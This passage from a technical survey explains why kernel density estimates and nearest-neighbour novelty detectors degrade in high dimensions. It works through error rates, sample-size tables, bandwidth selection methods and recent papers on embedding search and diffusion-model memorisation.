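where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard Gaussian, σ² is the variance of the noise and μ its fourth moment. The omitted terms depend on the true distances. If G grows faster than √d, the probability goes to 1. If G grows more slowly, it goes to 1/2 and the neighbours become random. The size of the noise affects how soon this happens but not which way it goes, provided that no single coordinate contributes an unlimited difference.

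In their test case x and y are both at the origin, and the i-th coordinate of z is i^(−1/α), so each new coordinate separates the points a little less than the last. The gap grows as d^(1 − 2/α), which puts the threshold at α = 4. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the formula gives these chances of finding the true neighbour:

| | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 5 | 88% | 97% |
| α = 3 | 57% | 53% |

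At α = 5 and 10,000 dimensions, the typical observed distances are 141.4 to the true neighbour and 142.9 to the other point. They differ by only 1%, but the true neighbour is still the nearer point 88% of the time. In simulations by Vandaele and colleagues, the relative contrast went to zero on both sides of the threshold, so it could not be used to tell informative distances from random ones. A clustering method they tried on two groups of noisy points in up to 10,000 dimensions also succeeded at α = 5 and failed at α = 3.

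The paper's tests use small artificial datasets, and it acknowledges that the condition is hard to check on real data, where the true points are hidden. The analysis explains why extra measurements can help or hurt. Each new measurement adds noise, so it helps only if it increases the true gap enough to outweigh that noise.

### Why search over neural embeddings still works

Search engines and chatbots often look up passages by comparing embeddings. Their indexes examine only a small part of the collection for each query and still find most of the true neighbours, which would be nearly impossible if all distances were equal. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2026) looks for properties of the embeddings that explain this. It calls a search problem stable if the ratio of farthest to nearest distance does not converge to 1 as the dimension grows.

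Lakshman and colleagues first checked that stability matters in practice, using a million vectors, 1,000 queries and two widely used kinds of index. On independent Gaussian coordinates, the share of the true ten nearest neighbours that the indexes found fell as the dimension rose, and the loss was already visible at 32 dimensions. On data with five clusters, the share held up. Published estimates of the intrinsic dimension of language-model embeddings run from about 20 to 60, so they argue that a low intrinsic dimension can't fully explain why nearest-neighbour search works on embeddings.

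One of their theorems covers sparse embeddings, which have tens of thousands of coordinates, nearly all of them zero. Under some technical conditions, stability follows if a few coordinates hold most of each vector's weight and the probability that a query and a document share heavy coordinates does not vanish. Pairs that share heavy coordinates are much closer than the rest, so the distances keep two different sizes, much as they do with clusters. In simulations, neither property was enough alone.

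Another theorem covers searches with a filter, such as "only products with free shipping". Many systems add a penalty to the distance of every item that fails the filter. A large enough penalty makes the search stable even if it was unstable before. This is a weakness in the definition of stability, because the penalty only pushes the failing items away. The items that pass can remain as hard to tell apart as before, even though the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest is now large enough to count as stable.

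The third setting represents each query and document by a set of vectors, roughly one per word. ColBERT, for example, matches each query vector with its nearest document vector and adds up the distances to get the Chamfer distance. Lakshman and colleagues prove that the Chamfer distance preserves stability if the individual vectors have a lasting gap between nearest and farthest and two milder conditions hold. Averaging the distances over all pairs of vectors instead can destroy stability. In their counterexample, every document contains the opposite of each of its vectors, so the averages cancel and all documents are equally far away.

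They then measured ColBERT embeddings on five text collections. The smallest ratio of farthest to nearest distance for any query ranged from 1.91 to 2.59 across the collections, and the other two conditions held in all five. The Gaussian cloud in a thousand dimensions had a ratio of 1.2, or about 1.5 with squared distances, so the embeddings have clearly more contrast than independent coordinates would. However, ColBERT's embeddings have a fixed size, so these ratios show contrast at that size rather than in the limit that defines stability. The queries also come from search benchmarks, where the collection normally contains something relevant, whereas a novelty detector must flag points with nothing similar in the collection.

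## How many examples does an accurate density estimate need?

A density-based detector must estimate the density at each point, so contrast between near and far examples is not enough. The kernel density estimate converges to the true density as the number of examples grows. The number needed for an accurate estimate depends on two kinds of error, one that increases with the bandwidth h and one that decreases.

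### Bias and variance

Different samples of n examples give different estimates of the density at a point x. The bias is the gap between the average of these estimates over many samples and the true density f(x), and the variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias.

On average, the estimate at x equals the true density averaged over the neighbourhood that one bump covers. Write a nearby point as x + hu, where u is the displacement measured in bandwidths. If the density is smooth, then

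f(x + hu) = f(x) + h · (slope along u) + (h²/2) · (curvature along u) + …

A bump is symmetric, so the slope term averages to zero: whatever the density gains on one side of x, it loses on the other. The curvature term survives. For a Gaussian kernel it gives

bias ≈ (h²/2) · Δf(x)

where Δf(x) is the sum of the second derivatives of f in the d coordinate directions. At a peak this sum is negative and the estimate comes out too low, while far out in the tails it comes out too high. The sample size n does not appear in the formula, so collecting more examples at a fixed h never removes the bias.

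The variance depends on how many examples lie within reach of x. That number is roughly n·hᵈ·f(x), and a random count fluctuates by about its square root. With the constants worked out,

variance ≈ R · f(x) / (n hᵈ)

where R is the integral of the squared kernel, (4π)^(−d/2) for a Gaussian. As Nishida (2026), in *Sparse Variable Sharpening in High-Dimensional Kernel Density Estimation*, points out, the curse arises mainly here, because for a fixed bandwidth the bias does not explicitly depend on the dimension.

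Younes adds the two errors and looks for the bandwidth that makes the total smallest. Let A = (Δf(x))²/4 and B = R·f(x). The mean squared error is then about

A h⁴ + B / (n hᵈ)

Setting its derivative with respect to h to zero gives 4Ah³ = dB/(n h^(d+1)), and therefore

h = ( dB / (4An) )^(1/(d+4))

At this bandwidth the variance is 4/d times the squared bias, so the total error is (1 + 4/d)·A·h⁴. Since h shrinks as n^(−1/(d+4)), the error shrinks as

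n^(−4/(d+4))

In one dimension, the mean squared error falls as n^(−4/5), not much slower than the 1/n rate for estimating a simple average. In a hundred dimensions, it falls as n^(−1/26), because the best bandwidth h hardly shrinks as examples are added. With ten times as many examples, the best bandwidth shrinks by 37% in one dimension, 15% in ten and only 2% in a hundred, because in high dimensions even a small reduction in h removes a large share of the examples within reach.

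Squared error is convenient but not necessary. Scott and Wand (1991), in *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates*, compared it with absolute error and found that the two measures gave nearly the same best bandwidth at a point in every dimension.

### From the rate to sample sizes

Cutting the squared error tenfold takes 10^((d+4)/4) times as many examples. That factor is about 18 for d = 1, about 3,200 for d = 10 and 10²⁶ for d = 100. Halving the typical error, which means quartering the squared error, takes about 6 times as many examples for d = 1, 128 times as many for d = 10 and 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times as many for d = 100.

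These factors describe how much an estimate improves from its current accuracy, but they don't give that accuracy. In the course notes *The Curse of Dimensionality*, the statistician Karl Gregory compares sample sizes across dimensions by assuming that the constants in the error formula are the same in every dimension. Under that assumption, matching the accuracy of 100 examples in one dimension takes 251 in two dimensions, about 630 in three and 63,096 in eight.

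The assumption is generous. Statisticians often quote a table of sample sizes from Silverman's *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (1986), which concerns a standard Gaussian density estimated at its centre with a Gaussian kernel. The numbers are easy to check, because averaging a Gaussian bump over Gaussian data gives another Gaussian and the error has an exact formula. As a fraction of the squared true density, the mean squared error at the centre is

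[1 − (1 + h²)^(−d/2)]² + (1/n) · [ (h²(2 + h²))^(−d/2) − (1 + h²)^(−d) ]

The table gives the smallest n, rounded to three significant figures, for which some bandwidth reduces this to 0.1, and the factor by which n must grow to reduce it another tenfold.

| Dimension d | Examples for a relative squared error of 0.1 | Multiply by this to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 18 |
| 2 | 19 | 32 |
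| 3 | 67 | 56 |
| 4 | 223 | 100 |
| 5 | 768 | 178 |
| 6 | 2,790 | 316 |
| 7 | 10,700 | 562 |
| 8 | 43,700 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 187,000 | 1,780 |
| 10 | 842,000 | 3,160 |

Between one and eight dimensions, each added dimension multiplies the required sample by three to five. Matching the accuracy of 4 examples in one dimension takes 43,700 examples in eight dimensions by the exact calculation, but only 28 under the equal-constants rule, so the constants that a rate leaves out can matter more than the rate. The exact calculation gives about 2 × 10¹³ examples for d = 20 and about 10⁹⁴ for d = 100.

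These samples give only modest accuracy. A relative squared error of 0.1 means the estimate is typically off by 32%. In ten dimensions, with 842,000 examples and the best bandwidth of 0.26, the estimate at the centre is on average 28% too low and varies by another 16% from sample to sample.

### Why no other estimator escapes

No method is better than averaging bumps for densities about which we know only that they are smooth. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Density Estimation* give the standard way to measure smoothness. For a whole number β, a density has smoothness β if its derivatives of order β − 1 change between any two points by at most a constant L times the distance between them. For β = 1, this limits how fast the density itself changes. For β = 2, it limits how fast the slope changes, which roughly means that the second derivatives are bounded, as the derivation above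 requires.

The minimax rate is the best speed at which any estimator's worst-case error over such a class can shrink as examples are added. For squared error it is

n^(−2β/(2β+d))

In *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* (2024), Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam credit this rate to papers the statistician Charles Stone published in 1980 and 1982. When β = 2, the rate is n^(−4/(d+4)), which the kernel estimate achieves.

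A lower bound has to cover every possible estimator, including ones nobody has thought of. The usual argument builds a large family of densities that a sample of n examples cannot tell apart:

1. Start with a flat density on the unit cube and divide the cube into cells with sides of length h, so that there are about h^(−d) cells.
2. In each cell add a small ripple that raises the density in one half and lowers it in the other. The smoothness limit allows a ripple of width h to have a height of about h^β and no more.
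3. Each ripple can point either way, independently of the others. Two choices per cell give 2^(number of cells) densities, all of them in the class.
4. A cell holds about n·hᵈ examples. The ripple shifts about n·hᵈ·h^β of them from one half to the other, while random fluctuation shifts about √(n·hᵈ).
5. Choose h so that the two shifts are equal, which happens at h = n^(−1/(2β+d)). The sample then says little about which way each ripple points.

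Any estimator must therefore get the direction wrong in a sizeable share of the cells. Each mistake produces a squared error of about h^(2β) throughout its cell, so the total squared error is also about h^(2β). Substituting the chosen h gives a total of about n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

With a million examples in ten dimensions and β = 2, ignoring constants, the cells have sides of 0.37. There are about 19,000 cells, each holding about 52 examples. A ripple changes the density by 14%, which moves about 7 examples from one half of a cell to the other, about as many as chance alone moves. The argument doesn't depend on kernels, so it also applies to nearest-neighbour estimates and neural networks.

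The rate improves with smoothness, but matching the one-dimensional rate n^(−4/5) in a hundred dimensions would require a density with smoothness β = 200. A kernel estimate can exploit smoothness above 2 only if its kernel takes negative values in places. The estimated density can then fall below zero, where the novelty score −log f(x) is undefined.

### What the worst case leaves out

The minimax rate describes the hardest density in the class, and real data might be much easier. Younes notes that the theory does not show how often an estimator beats its worst case. The kernel estimate gains little from an easier density, because for almost every density its error with the best bandwidth is of order n^(−4/(d+4)) wherever the density is positive and the curvature sum is not zero. A Gaussian is about as easy as a density gets. Someone who knew that the data were Gaussian could fit a mean and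 a covariance matrix, and in ten dimensions fewer than 200 examples would bring the relative squared error at the centre below 0.1. The kernel estimate needs 842,000 because it does not use that knowledge.

To do better, an estimator has to assume something beyond smoothness, and the assumption has to be roughly true. The most familiar such assumption is low intrinsic dimension, which a later section covers. Vandermeulen and colleagues study another, which applies even when the data spread through the whole space. They represent each variable as a node in a graph and assume that two groups of variables are independent given the values of any set of variables that separates them in the graph. In a sequence such as a sound recording, for example, each value might depend directly only on its immediate neighbours, so the graph would be a path.

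A property called graph resilience controls the sample size. The resilience r is the smallest number of steps needed to remove every node, where each step removes one node from every remaining connected piece of the graph. For a path of seven nodes, removing the middle node leaves two paths of three, removing their middle nodes leaves four single nodes, and one more step removes those, so r = 3. A path of 1,023 nodes takes at most ten steps. A star, in which one central variable is connected to all the others, takes two steps however many variables there are. If every variable depends directly on every other, r equals the number of variables, d, and the structure gives no advantage.

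Vandermeulen and colleagues assume smoothness β = 1 and measure error by the integral of the absolute difference between the true and estimated densities. With no structure, the error shrinks as n^(−1/(d+2)). With a graph of resilience r, it shrinks as n^(−1/(r+2)), up to logarithmic factors, even when the estimator is given r but not the graph. For the path of 1,023 variables, halving the error then takes about 4,000 times as many examples, compared with 2^1025 times as many without the structure.

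As with the kernel estimate, the rate is more encouraging than the sample size. Their bound on the number of examples is of order

r · d^(r/2+1) · L^r / ε^(r+2)

for an error of ε, again up to logarithms. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, a star of a hundred variables needs in the order of 2 × 10⁸ examples. For the path of 1,023 variables, the factor r·d^(r/2+1) alone is about 10¹⁹. Images gain even less. Treating a picture as a grid in which each pixel depends directly on its neighbours gives a resilience that grows as √d, and for a 31-by-31 grid their formula guarantees only r ≤ 128. That is far below 961, the number of pixels, but halving the error could still take 2^130 times as many examples.

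Nishida makes a simpler assumption and multiplies a joint density estimate for a chosen group of variables by a separate one-dimensional estimate for each of the rest. With s variables in the group, the estimation error is of order n^(−4/(s+4)) for the group plus n^(−4/5) for each remaining variable. If the chosen variables do not form a separate group, there is also an approximation error that more data does not remove.

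That last error can make an estimator useless for novelty detection. In the example of the ten sensors that always agree, let their shared reading be spread evenly between 0 and 1. An estimator that multiplies a separate one-dimensional density for each sensor gives the same density everywhere in the cube, because each of the ten densities is flat. It would rate five sensors reading 0.2 and five reading 0.8 as no more unusual than all ten reading 0.5. The estimator converges quickly, but it treats the sensors as independent, so it can't detect a fault from their disagreement.

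### Error where the threshold lies

The variance formula also shows how much worse the estimate becomes in the tail, where a detector's threshold lies. Dividing the variance formula by f(x)² gives the relative variance of the estimate,

R / (n hᵈ f(x))

with the density in the denominator. For a fixed bandwidth, the relative error therefore grows as 1/√f(x) as the density falls. Where the density is a ten-thousandth of its peak, the random error is about a hundred times as large a share of the true value as it is at the peak.

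A density estimate can have a low average error and still be useless outside the detection threshold. The usual error measure adds up the squared error over the whole space, and the variance part of that error is proportional to the density f(x). The region outside a 5% false-alarm threshold therefore contributes only about 5% of the total variance.

Even in one dimension, a single bump width may not suit both the tail and the main part of a distribution. Silverman estimates the density of 86 patients' lengths of psychiatric treatment, which have a long right tail. Bumps 20 days wide leave spurious noise in the tail. At 60 days, a slight bump remains in the tail, while the main part of the distribution already looks too broad. Silverman removes the noise in this case by widening the bumps where examples are sparse, in proportion to the distance to a near neighbour.

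The exact formula for the Gaussian extends to points away from the centre, so we can see how accurate the density estimate from 842,000 examples in ten dimensions is where a detector needs it. The table compares the bandwidth that is best at the centre with one about twice as wide.

| Place | Distance from centre | Density, with the peak = 1 | Typical error, h = 0.26 | Typical error, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
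| Centre | 0 | 1 | 32% | 67% |
| Average normal point | 3.16 | 1/148 | 206% | 13% |
| 5% threshold | 4.28 | about 1/9,400 | 1,750% | 128% |

At the threshold, the estimate from the narrower bumps has a typical error of about 18 times the true density. It is near zero in most places and spikes wherever an example lies nearby. With bumps this narrow, it would take about 12 billion examples to make the estimate as accurate at the threshold as it is at the centre. The wider bumps do better everywhere except at the centre, where few normal points occur. Their 13% error for an average point is partly luck, because a Gaussian's curvature sum is zero at a distance of √d from the centre, so most of the bias cancels there.

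However, a detector only needs to rank points correctly, and a poor density estimate can still do that. With h = 0.5, the estimate at the threshold is on average twice the true density and varies by about 36% around that average. The estimated density falls steeply with distance there, so a 36% error moves the boundary by only about 0.1 units at a distance of 4.28. The accepted region would therefore still be quite good.

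Blurring a Gaussian with wide bumps preserves the ranking of points, because the result is a slightly wider Gaussian whose contours are still spheres around the same centre. Wide bumps would distort the ranking if the normal data had a narrow gap or a tight relation between variables, as happened with the two groups of sensor readings when the bumps were too wide to show the gap between them.

The Carnegie Mellon University notes call it "hopeless" to estimate a high-dimensional density precisely and suggest estimating a blurred version instead. For a fixed bandwidth h, the error in the blurred density shrinks at about n^(−1/2), up to a logarithm. The notes describe this rate as independent of dimension, and its exponent is, but the constant contains hᵈ. With h = 0.5 in a hundred dimensions, it would take about 4 × 10³⁷ examples for the random error at an average Gaussian point to fall to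 the size of the blurred density itself. Heavier blurring lowers that number but hides more novelties.

A detector can control its false alarm rate however poor its density estimate is. The notes describe a method that adds the new point to the n examples, estimates the density from all n + 1 points, and ranks the new point's density among the n + 1 values. If the new point comes from the same distribution as the examples, it is equally likely to take any rank. Flagging it only when it ranks in the lowest 5% keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, in any dimension and with any sample size. The guarantee does not cover missed novelties. When the density estimate is poor, the detector stays within the 5% limit only by accepting large empty regions, and it misses any novelties that fall there.

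## How should the bandwidth be chosen when there are many dimensions?

The formula for the best bandwidth contains the curvature of the true density, which is unknown, so practical methods either assume a shape for the density or try candidate bandwidths on the examples. But outlier detectors based on kernel estimates generally leave the bandwidth to the user, as Kandanaarachchi and Hyndman (2021) observe in *Leave-one-out Kernel Density Estimates for Outlier Detection*.

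### Rules that assume a Gaussian

If the data were Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, we would know the curvature everywhere, and minimising the total squared error would give

h = σ · (4/(d + 2))^(1/(d+4)) · n^(−1/(d+4))

This is Silverman's rule. Scott's rule leaves out the middle factor, which stays between 0.92 and 1.06 in every dimension. In one dimension, Silverman's rule becomes 1.06 · σ · n^(−1/5). *Outlying Property Detection with Numerical Attributes* (2013) uses this form in its outlier detector.

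For the six sensor readings 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10, the rule gives h = 2.9, almost the width of 3 at which the detector accepted points in the gap between the two groups. The standard deviation is large because the readings form two groups, but the rule uses it as if it were the width of a single hump.

In many dimensions the rule's bandwidth also hardly depends on the amount of data. With n = 10,000, Scott's factor n^(−1/(d+4)) is 0.16 in one dimension, 0.52 in ten, 0.92 in a hundred and 0.98 in 500. A trillion examples in 500 dimensions would lower it only to 0.95, so the bumps would still be about as wide as the data in each dimension. They hardly overlap even so, because a bump of width 0.98 in 500 dimensions holds nearly all its probability about 22 units from its centre, while two standard Gaussian points are typically 31.6 apart.

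### Letting the examples choose

Least-squares cross-validation starts from the squared error between the estimate f̂ and the true density f:

∫(f̂ − f)² = ∫f̂² − 2∫f̂·f + ∫f²

The last term is the same for every bandwidth, so it can't affect the choice. The first needs only the estimate. The middle one contains the average of f̂ over fresh points from the true density, and the method imitates fresh points by leaving out each example in turn:

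LSCV(h) = ∫f̂² − (2/n) · [ f̂₋₁(x₁) + … + f̂₋ₙ(xₙ) ]

Here f̂₋ᵢ is the estimate built from every example except xᵢ. The designer computes LSCV for a range of bandwidths and keeps the one with the lowest value. With Gaussian bumps, both terms can be computed directly from the differences between pairs of examples (supplement to *Amortized Bandwidth Learning for Kernel Density Estimation under Logarithmic Score*, 2026).

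Leave-one-out likelihood uses logarithms instead of squares:

1. Pick a candidate bandwidth.
2. For each example, estimate the density there from all the other examples.
3. Add up the logarithms of these densities.
4. Repeat for other bandwidths and keep the one with the highest total.

The novelty score is −log f, so this procedure picks the bandwidth that gives left-out normal examples the lowest average novelty score. Bumps that are too narrow give a left-out example almost no density from the others, while bumps that are too wide spread the density thinly over regions with no examples. For the six readings, the procedure picks h ≈ 1.25. With a threshold set on left-out examples, the detector correctly flags the gap.

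Leaving the example out is essential, because otherwise the total would grow without limit as h shrinks and the spike over each example grows taller. *Learning, Visualizing, and Exploiting a Model for the Intrinsic Value* (2016), a study of batted baseballs, makes this point, but it left out blocks of examples because its dataset was too large for leaving out one at a time. *LOSDD* (2022) adds that a search for the best bandwidth can get stuck at a value that is only locally best.

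### One width or a whole matrix

A single h makes every bump round. A more general estimate replaces h with a symmetric matrix H, which can stretch the bumps along some directions and tilt them to follow correlations:

f(x) = (1/n) · |H|^(−1/2) · [ K(H^(−1/2)(x − x₁)) + … + K(H^(−1/2)(x − xₙ)) ]

The determinant |H| keeps the total probability at one, as hᵈ did. A symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, which is 55 in ten dimensions, 5,050 in a hundred and 295,296 in 768, a common size for text embeddings. *Density-based Denoising of Point Cloud* (2016) uses leave-one-out cross-validation to choose the whole matrix, but its points are three-dimensional, so the matrix has six free entries.

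Copying the shape of the bumps from the data and searching only for their overall size takes less computation. Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner (2026), in *When lookout sees crackle*, do this by rotating and rescaling the data until its coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, and then using round bumps. They use a robust covariance estimate, which a few outliers can't distort much. The covariance matrix also has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, but estimating them does not require a search.

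Rescaling makes the bumps fit the data better, but it does not change the exponent in the error rate. Round bumps are already the ideal shape for independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1, yet 842,000 examples were needed for such data in ten dimensions.

### When a training point scores itself

The six readings also showed that an example looks too normal when its own bump is included in its density estimate, and this effect grows quickly with dimension. The bump adds K(0)/(n·hᵈ) to the estimated density at that point, so the example's novelty score cannot exceed a fixed limit, however isolated it is.

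Take 10,000 points from a standard Gaussian in a hundred dimensions and use Scott's bandwidth of 0.915. Each example's own bump supplies practically all the density there, and every example scores about 92. A new point from the same distribution has no bump of its own. Its nearest example is about 11 units away, and its score is around 160. A threshold set on the examples' own scores would therefore flag every new normal point. Removing the example's own bump fixes this with little extra work:

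f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = (n · f̂(xᵢ) − K(0)/hᵈ) / (n − 1)

The left-out scores are also around 160, and a threshold set on them gives the intended false-alarm rate.

Duplicates bring the problem back, because a left-out example that has an exact copy still gets a high density from the copy's kernel. *A flexible method for estimating luminosity functions via Kernel Density Estimation* (2022) encountered this in astronomical data with repeated redshifts and left out all the repeats together, which it calls a "leave-more-out" estimator. Sensor logs and video frames contain many near-copies, so a designer should leave out whole stretches of the recording at a time.

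A designer who has tuned many bandwidth parameters on left-out scores needs fresh normal examples to set the threshold, because the tuning has lowered those scores. The effect is small for one parameter but could be large for thousands.

### Three regimes in high dimensions

The classical theory keeps d fixed while n grows. Biroli and Mézard (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, let both grow together, with the ratio α = (log n)/d fixed. They consider a typical point x from the true density and ask how the estimate at x behaves when the examples are drawn afresh. As the bandwidth shrinks, it passes through three regimes:

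- **Above a border h_CLT**, very many examples contribute and the central limit theorem holds. The estimate scatters around its average in a Gaussian way, and the scatter is small relative to the average.
- **Between h_CLT and a lower border h_G**, only the law of large numbers holds. The estimate is still close to its average, but its deviations are heavy-tailed, because an unusually close example occasionally adds a large amount.
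- **Below h_G**, the few closest examples supply nearly the whole sum. The average over all possible datasets is now far above the value in a typical one, because rare datasets with an example very close to x dominate it.

We can derive h_G by counting examples. Let u be the squared distance from x to an example, divided by d. Among n = e^(αd) examples, the expected number at a given u is about e^(d(α − J(u))), where J(u) measures how rare that distance is. Each adds an amount proportional to e^(−du/(2h²)) to the density estimate at x. Nearer examples are rarer but add more, and the product of the two expressions peaks at some distance. Reducing h moves this peak inwards, to distances with fewer examples. At h = h_G, the expected number of examples at the peak falls to about one. For smaller h, there is typically no example at the peak, and the estimate depends on the nearest examples.

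This mathematics also describes the random energy model, a simple physical model of disordered materials in which the few lowest-energy states dominate below a critical temperature. *Nadaraya-Watson kernel smoothing as a random energy model* (2024) finds the same kind of transition in kernel regression, which predicts a value by averaging the values at nearby examples.

For standard Gaussian data and Gaussian bumps, Biroli and Mézard's equation for the lower border becomes

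α = ½ · [ log(1 + 1/h²) − (1/h²) / (1 + 1/h²)² ]

At α = 0.1, the borders are h_CLT ≈ 1.61 and h_G ≈ 1.37. Biroli and Mézard simulated this case with 164 points in 51 dimensions. The estimates clustered around their average at h = 3 but well away from it at h = 0.9, where their distribution had such a heavy tail that the average is a poor guide to the estimate from a typical dataset.

For a million Gaussian points in 768 dimensions, α is 0.018 and the equation gives h_G ≈ 2.36, so bumps must be more than twice as wide as the data before many examples contribute. The dataset would need about 10^74 points to bring h_G down to 1, where bumps as wide as the data would average over many examples.

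The paper's overview and one of its lemmas describe the borders as rising with α, but another passage describes them as falling. The formulas imply that they fall, which also makes sense because a narrower bump can still reach many examples when there are more of them.

### The best bandwidth leaves only the nearest example

Biroli and Mézard judge an estimate by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true density, which is the average of log(f/f̂) over points drawn from f. It is zero only for a perfect estimate and large when f̂ is far too low where normal points occur. They avoid squared error because, for narrow bumps, rare datasets dominate its average. This is also a reason against using least-squares cross-validation in many dimensions. Leave-one-out likelihood is more suitable because maximising it amounts to minimising an estimate of the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

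For Gaussian data, the divergence falls as h shrinks all the way down to h_G, and it is still falling there. Below h_G, the nearest example's bump gives the estimate to leading order. If r is the distance to that example, the novelty score is

−log f̂(x) ≈ log n + d · log h + (d/2) · log 2π + r²/(2h²)

Only two terms depend on h. Setting the derivative of d·log h + r²/(2h²) to zero gives

h = r/√d

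Nearly all of a bump's probability lies about h√d from its centre, so the best bandwidth h makes h√d roughly equal to the distance from a new normal point to its nearest example. For the million points in 768 dimensions, that distance is about 34.7, so the best bandwidth is 1.25, well below the border of 2.36.

Only the r²/(2h²) term in this score differs between points, so the kernel detector ranks new points by their distance to the nearest example, just as the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 does. Changing h within this regime changes the scores but hardly changes their order.

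The formula ignores the other examples, which typically change the score by only about one unit. That is negligible in the earlier example of a million points in a thousand dimensions, where shifting every measurement of a new point by half a standard deviation raises the score by more than 60 at the best bandwidth.

Biroli and Mézard tested the theory with 10,000 Gaussian points in a thousand dimensions. They used 200 fresh points to estimate the divergence at a range of bandwidths for three kernel shapes, and the estimates closely matched the predicted curves. They report α = 0.004 for this test, a value that comes from a base-10 logarithm. The formulas require the natural logarithm, which gives 0.0092.

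The table gives the formulas' predictions for this and other cases, with bandwidths in standard deviations. The last row shows the factor by which the estimate at a typical normal point falls below the true density, even at the best bandwidth.

| | n = 164, d = 51 | n = 10,000, d = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000, d = 768 | n = 1,000,000, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott's rule | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
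| Best bandwidth by divergence | 1.04 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.51 |
| Border h_G | 1.37 | 2.85 | 2.36 | 0.52 |
| Border h_CLT | 1.61 | 3.38 | 2.80 | 0.61 |
| Shortfall at the best bandwidth | about 1,000 | about 10^117 | about 10^81 | about 1.3 |

The last column is approximate because the theory assumes a large d, but the contrast between 20 and 768 dimensions is clear. In 20 dimensions, a million examples give a reasonable density estimate, and the best bandwidth is almost on the border, so averaging over neighbours still makes some difference. In 768 independent dimensions, the estimate is useful only as a distance, not as a density.

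Real embeddings probably lie between these two columns. Biroli and Mézard's results cover densities for which the distances from a typical point behave predictably, such as Gaussians, densities with independent coordinates, and finite mixtures of these. Their proof that the best bandwidth lies below h_G requires a further condition, which Gaussians satisfy.

*Factor-Assisted Density Estimation* (2026) studies data in which a few hidden factors drive many coordinates. The ideal bandwidth is of order n^(−1/(2β+m)), where n is the number of examples, β is the smoothness and m is the number of factors. With 10,000 examples, β = 2 and three factors, the formula gives 0.27 regardless of the number of coordinates. However, reaching this ideal requires enough coordinates to recover the factors accurately.

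### The border depends on where you look

The border h_G applies to typical points, but a novelty detector also has to score unusual ones. The same counting argument gives a border for a point at any distance from the centre. In the 768-dimensional example, the border is about 1.76 at the centre and rises above 2.36 for points farther out than usual. The best bandwidth, 1.25, is below the border everywhere, so the nearest examples determine the score at every point. Their influence is strongest far from the centre, where a detector must place its boundary.

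Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, develop this local view for bumps with a hard edge. Let p be the probability that a random example's bump covers x, so that with n examples, n·p bumps cover x on average. In the limit of many dimensions, the estimate at x approaches the local average of the true density if n·p grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and it is zero if n·p shrinks exponentially. The same bandwidth can therefore give smooth estimates in crowded regions and isolated spikes in sparse ones.

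Merger and Goldt apply this to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A diffusion model trained perfectly on a finite dataset would learn a kernel density estimate of its training images, with a bandwidth set by the noise level. Where the bumps don't overlap, the model can only reproduce training images. Merger and Goldt trained models on subsets of two image collections, small photographs of objects and animals and portraits of celebrities. Training images in sparse regions were copied more often, and a single model produced both copies and new images. Trucks and cars, which vary more, were copied more than aeroplanes and ships.

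The change with sparsity was gradual, whereas the theory predicts a sharp switch. Merger and Goldt suspect this is because real images have finitely many dimensions. They also note that a trained model may measure distance between its own representations of images rather than between their pixels, which would change the bumps.

### Variable sharpening

Nishida's hybrid estimator, which models some variables jointly and the rest one at a time, sets the bandwidth for each variable j through a whole-number sharpness τⱼ. The sharpnesses add up to a fixed budget. Along variable j, the joint bump has variance h²/τⱼ, so a sharpness of 4 makes the bump half as wide as a sharpness of 1. A variable with sharpness 0 is left out of the joint part and gets its own one-dimensional estimate. The budget can be divided in a huge number of ways, so Nishida uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population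 of candidate divisions, scores each by least-squares cross-validation and recombines the best ones.

In one test, ten Gaussian variables formed a chain in which neighbours had a correlation of 0.4. The best number of variables to model jointly rose with the sample size, from three for 100 or 250 examples to four for 500 or 1,000, six for 10,000 and all ten for a million. Choosing which variables to model jointly gets around the problem with reference rules, because extra data changes that choice even when it barely changes h.

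With 250 simulated examples from this chain, the sharpened estimate had a squared error of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, against 15.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the ordinary ten-dimensional estimate. The ordinary estimate was less accurate than an estimate of zero everywhere, which would have had an error of 7.0 × 10⁻⁶. With the ideal bandwidth, the ordinary estimate's error would have averaged 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, so most of its error came from the choice of bandwidth. Another method, which builds the density from one-dimensional projections, had a lower error than both the sharpened and ordinary estimates, at 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. Nishida attributes this to the data being Gaussian.

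After a transformation removed linear correlations from the results of 614 decathletes, all ten runs of the algorithm chose the long jump, the pole vault and the 1500 metres as the joint group. Nishida did not test the estimator as a novelty detector. It would miss an unusual combination of any events outside the joint group.

### Choosing for detection

All these methods aim at an accurate density, but a detector needs a good ranking near its threshold. Hyndman and colleagues say they care more about the tails than about overall squared error. Their detector, lookout, grows a ball around every example and records the distances at which separate groups of balls merge. The original version set the bandwidth just below the largest jump in these distances. The new one uses their 98th percentile, so a few distant outliers can't affect it much. Hyndman and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate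 converges to the true density as examples accumulate. With more than four variables, its bumps shrink more slowly than they would if the bandwidth were chosen to minimize squared error, so they end up wider.

In two-dimensional simulations, the new version usually did at least as well as the old one. On some illustrative datasets it caught more anomalies but also raised more false alarms. In six dimensions, with 400 normal points and five anomalies, the two versions ranked points equally well. These tests can't isolate the effect of the bandwidth, because the new version also changes the scaling of the data and the way it sets the threshold.

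Hyndman and colleagues report good results up to about 20 dimensions and expect trouble in very high ones. Their test with the most dimensions had 500 points spread evenly in a 20-dimensional cube. They moved one point's coordinates to 0.9, one at a time. Once all 20 had moved, the point's squared distance from the centre was 4.6 standard deviations above average, so a much simpler detector based on that distance would also have found it.

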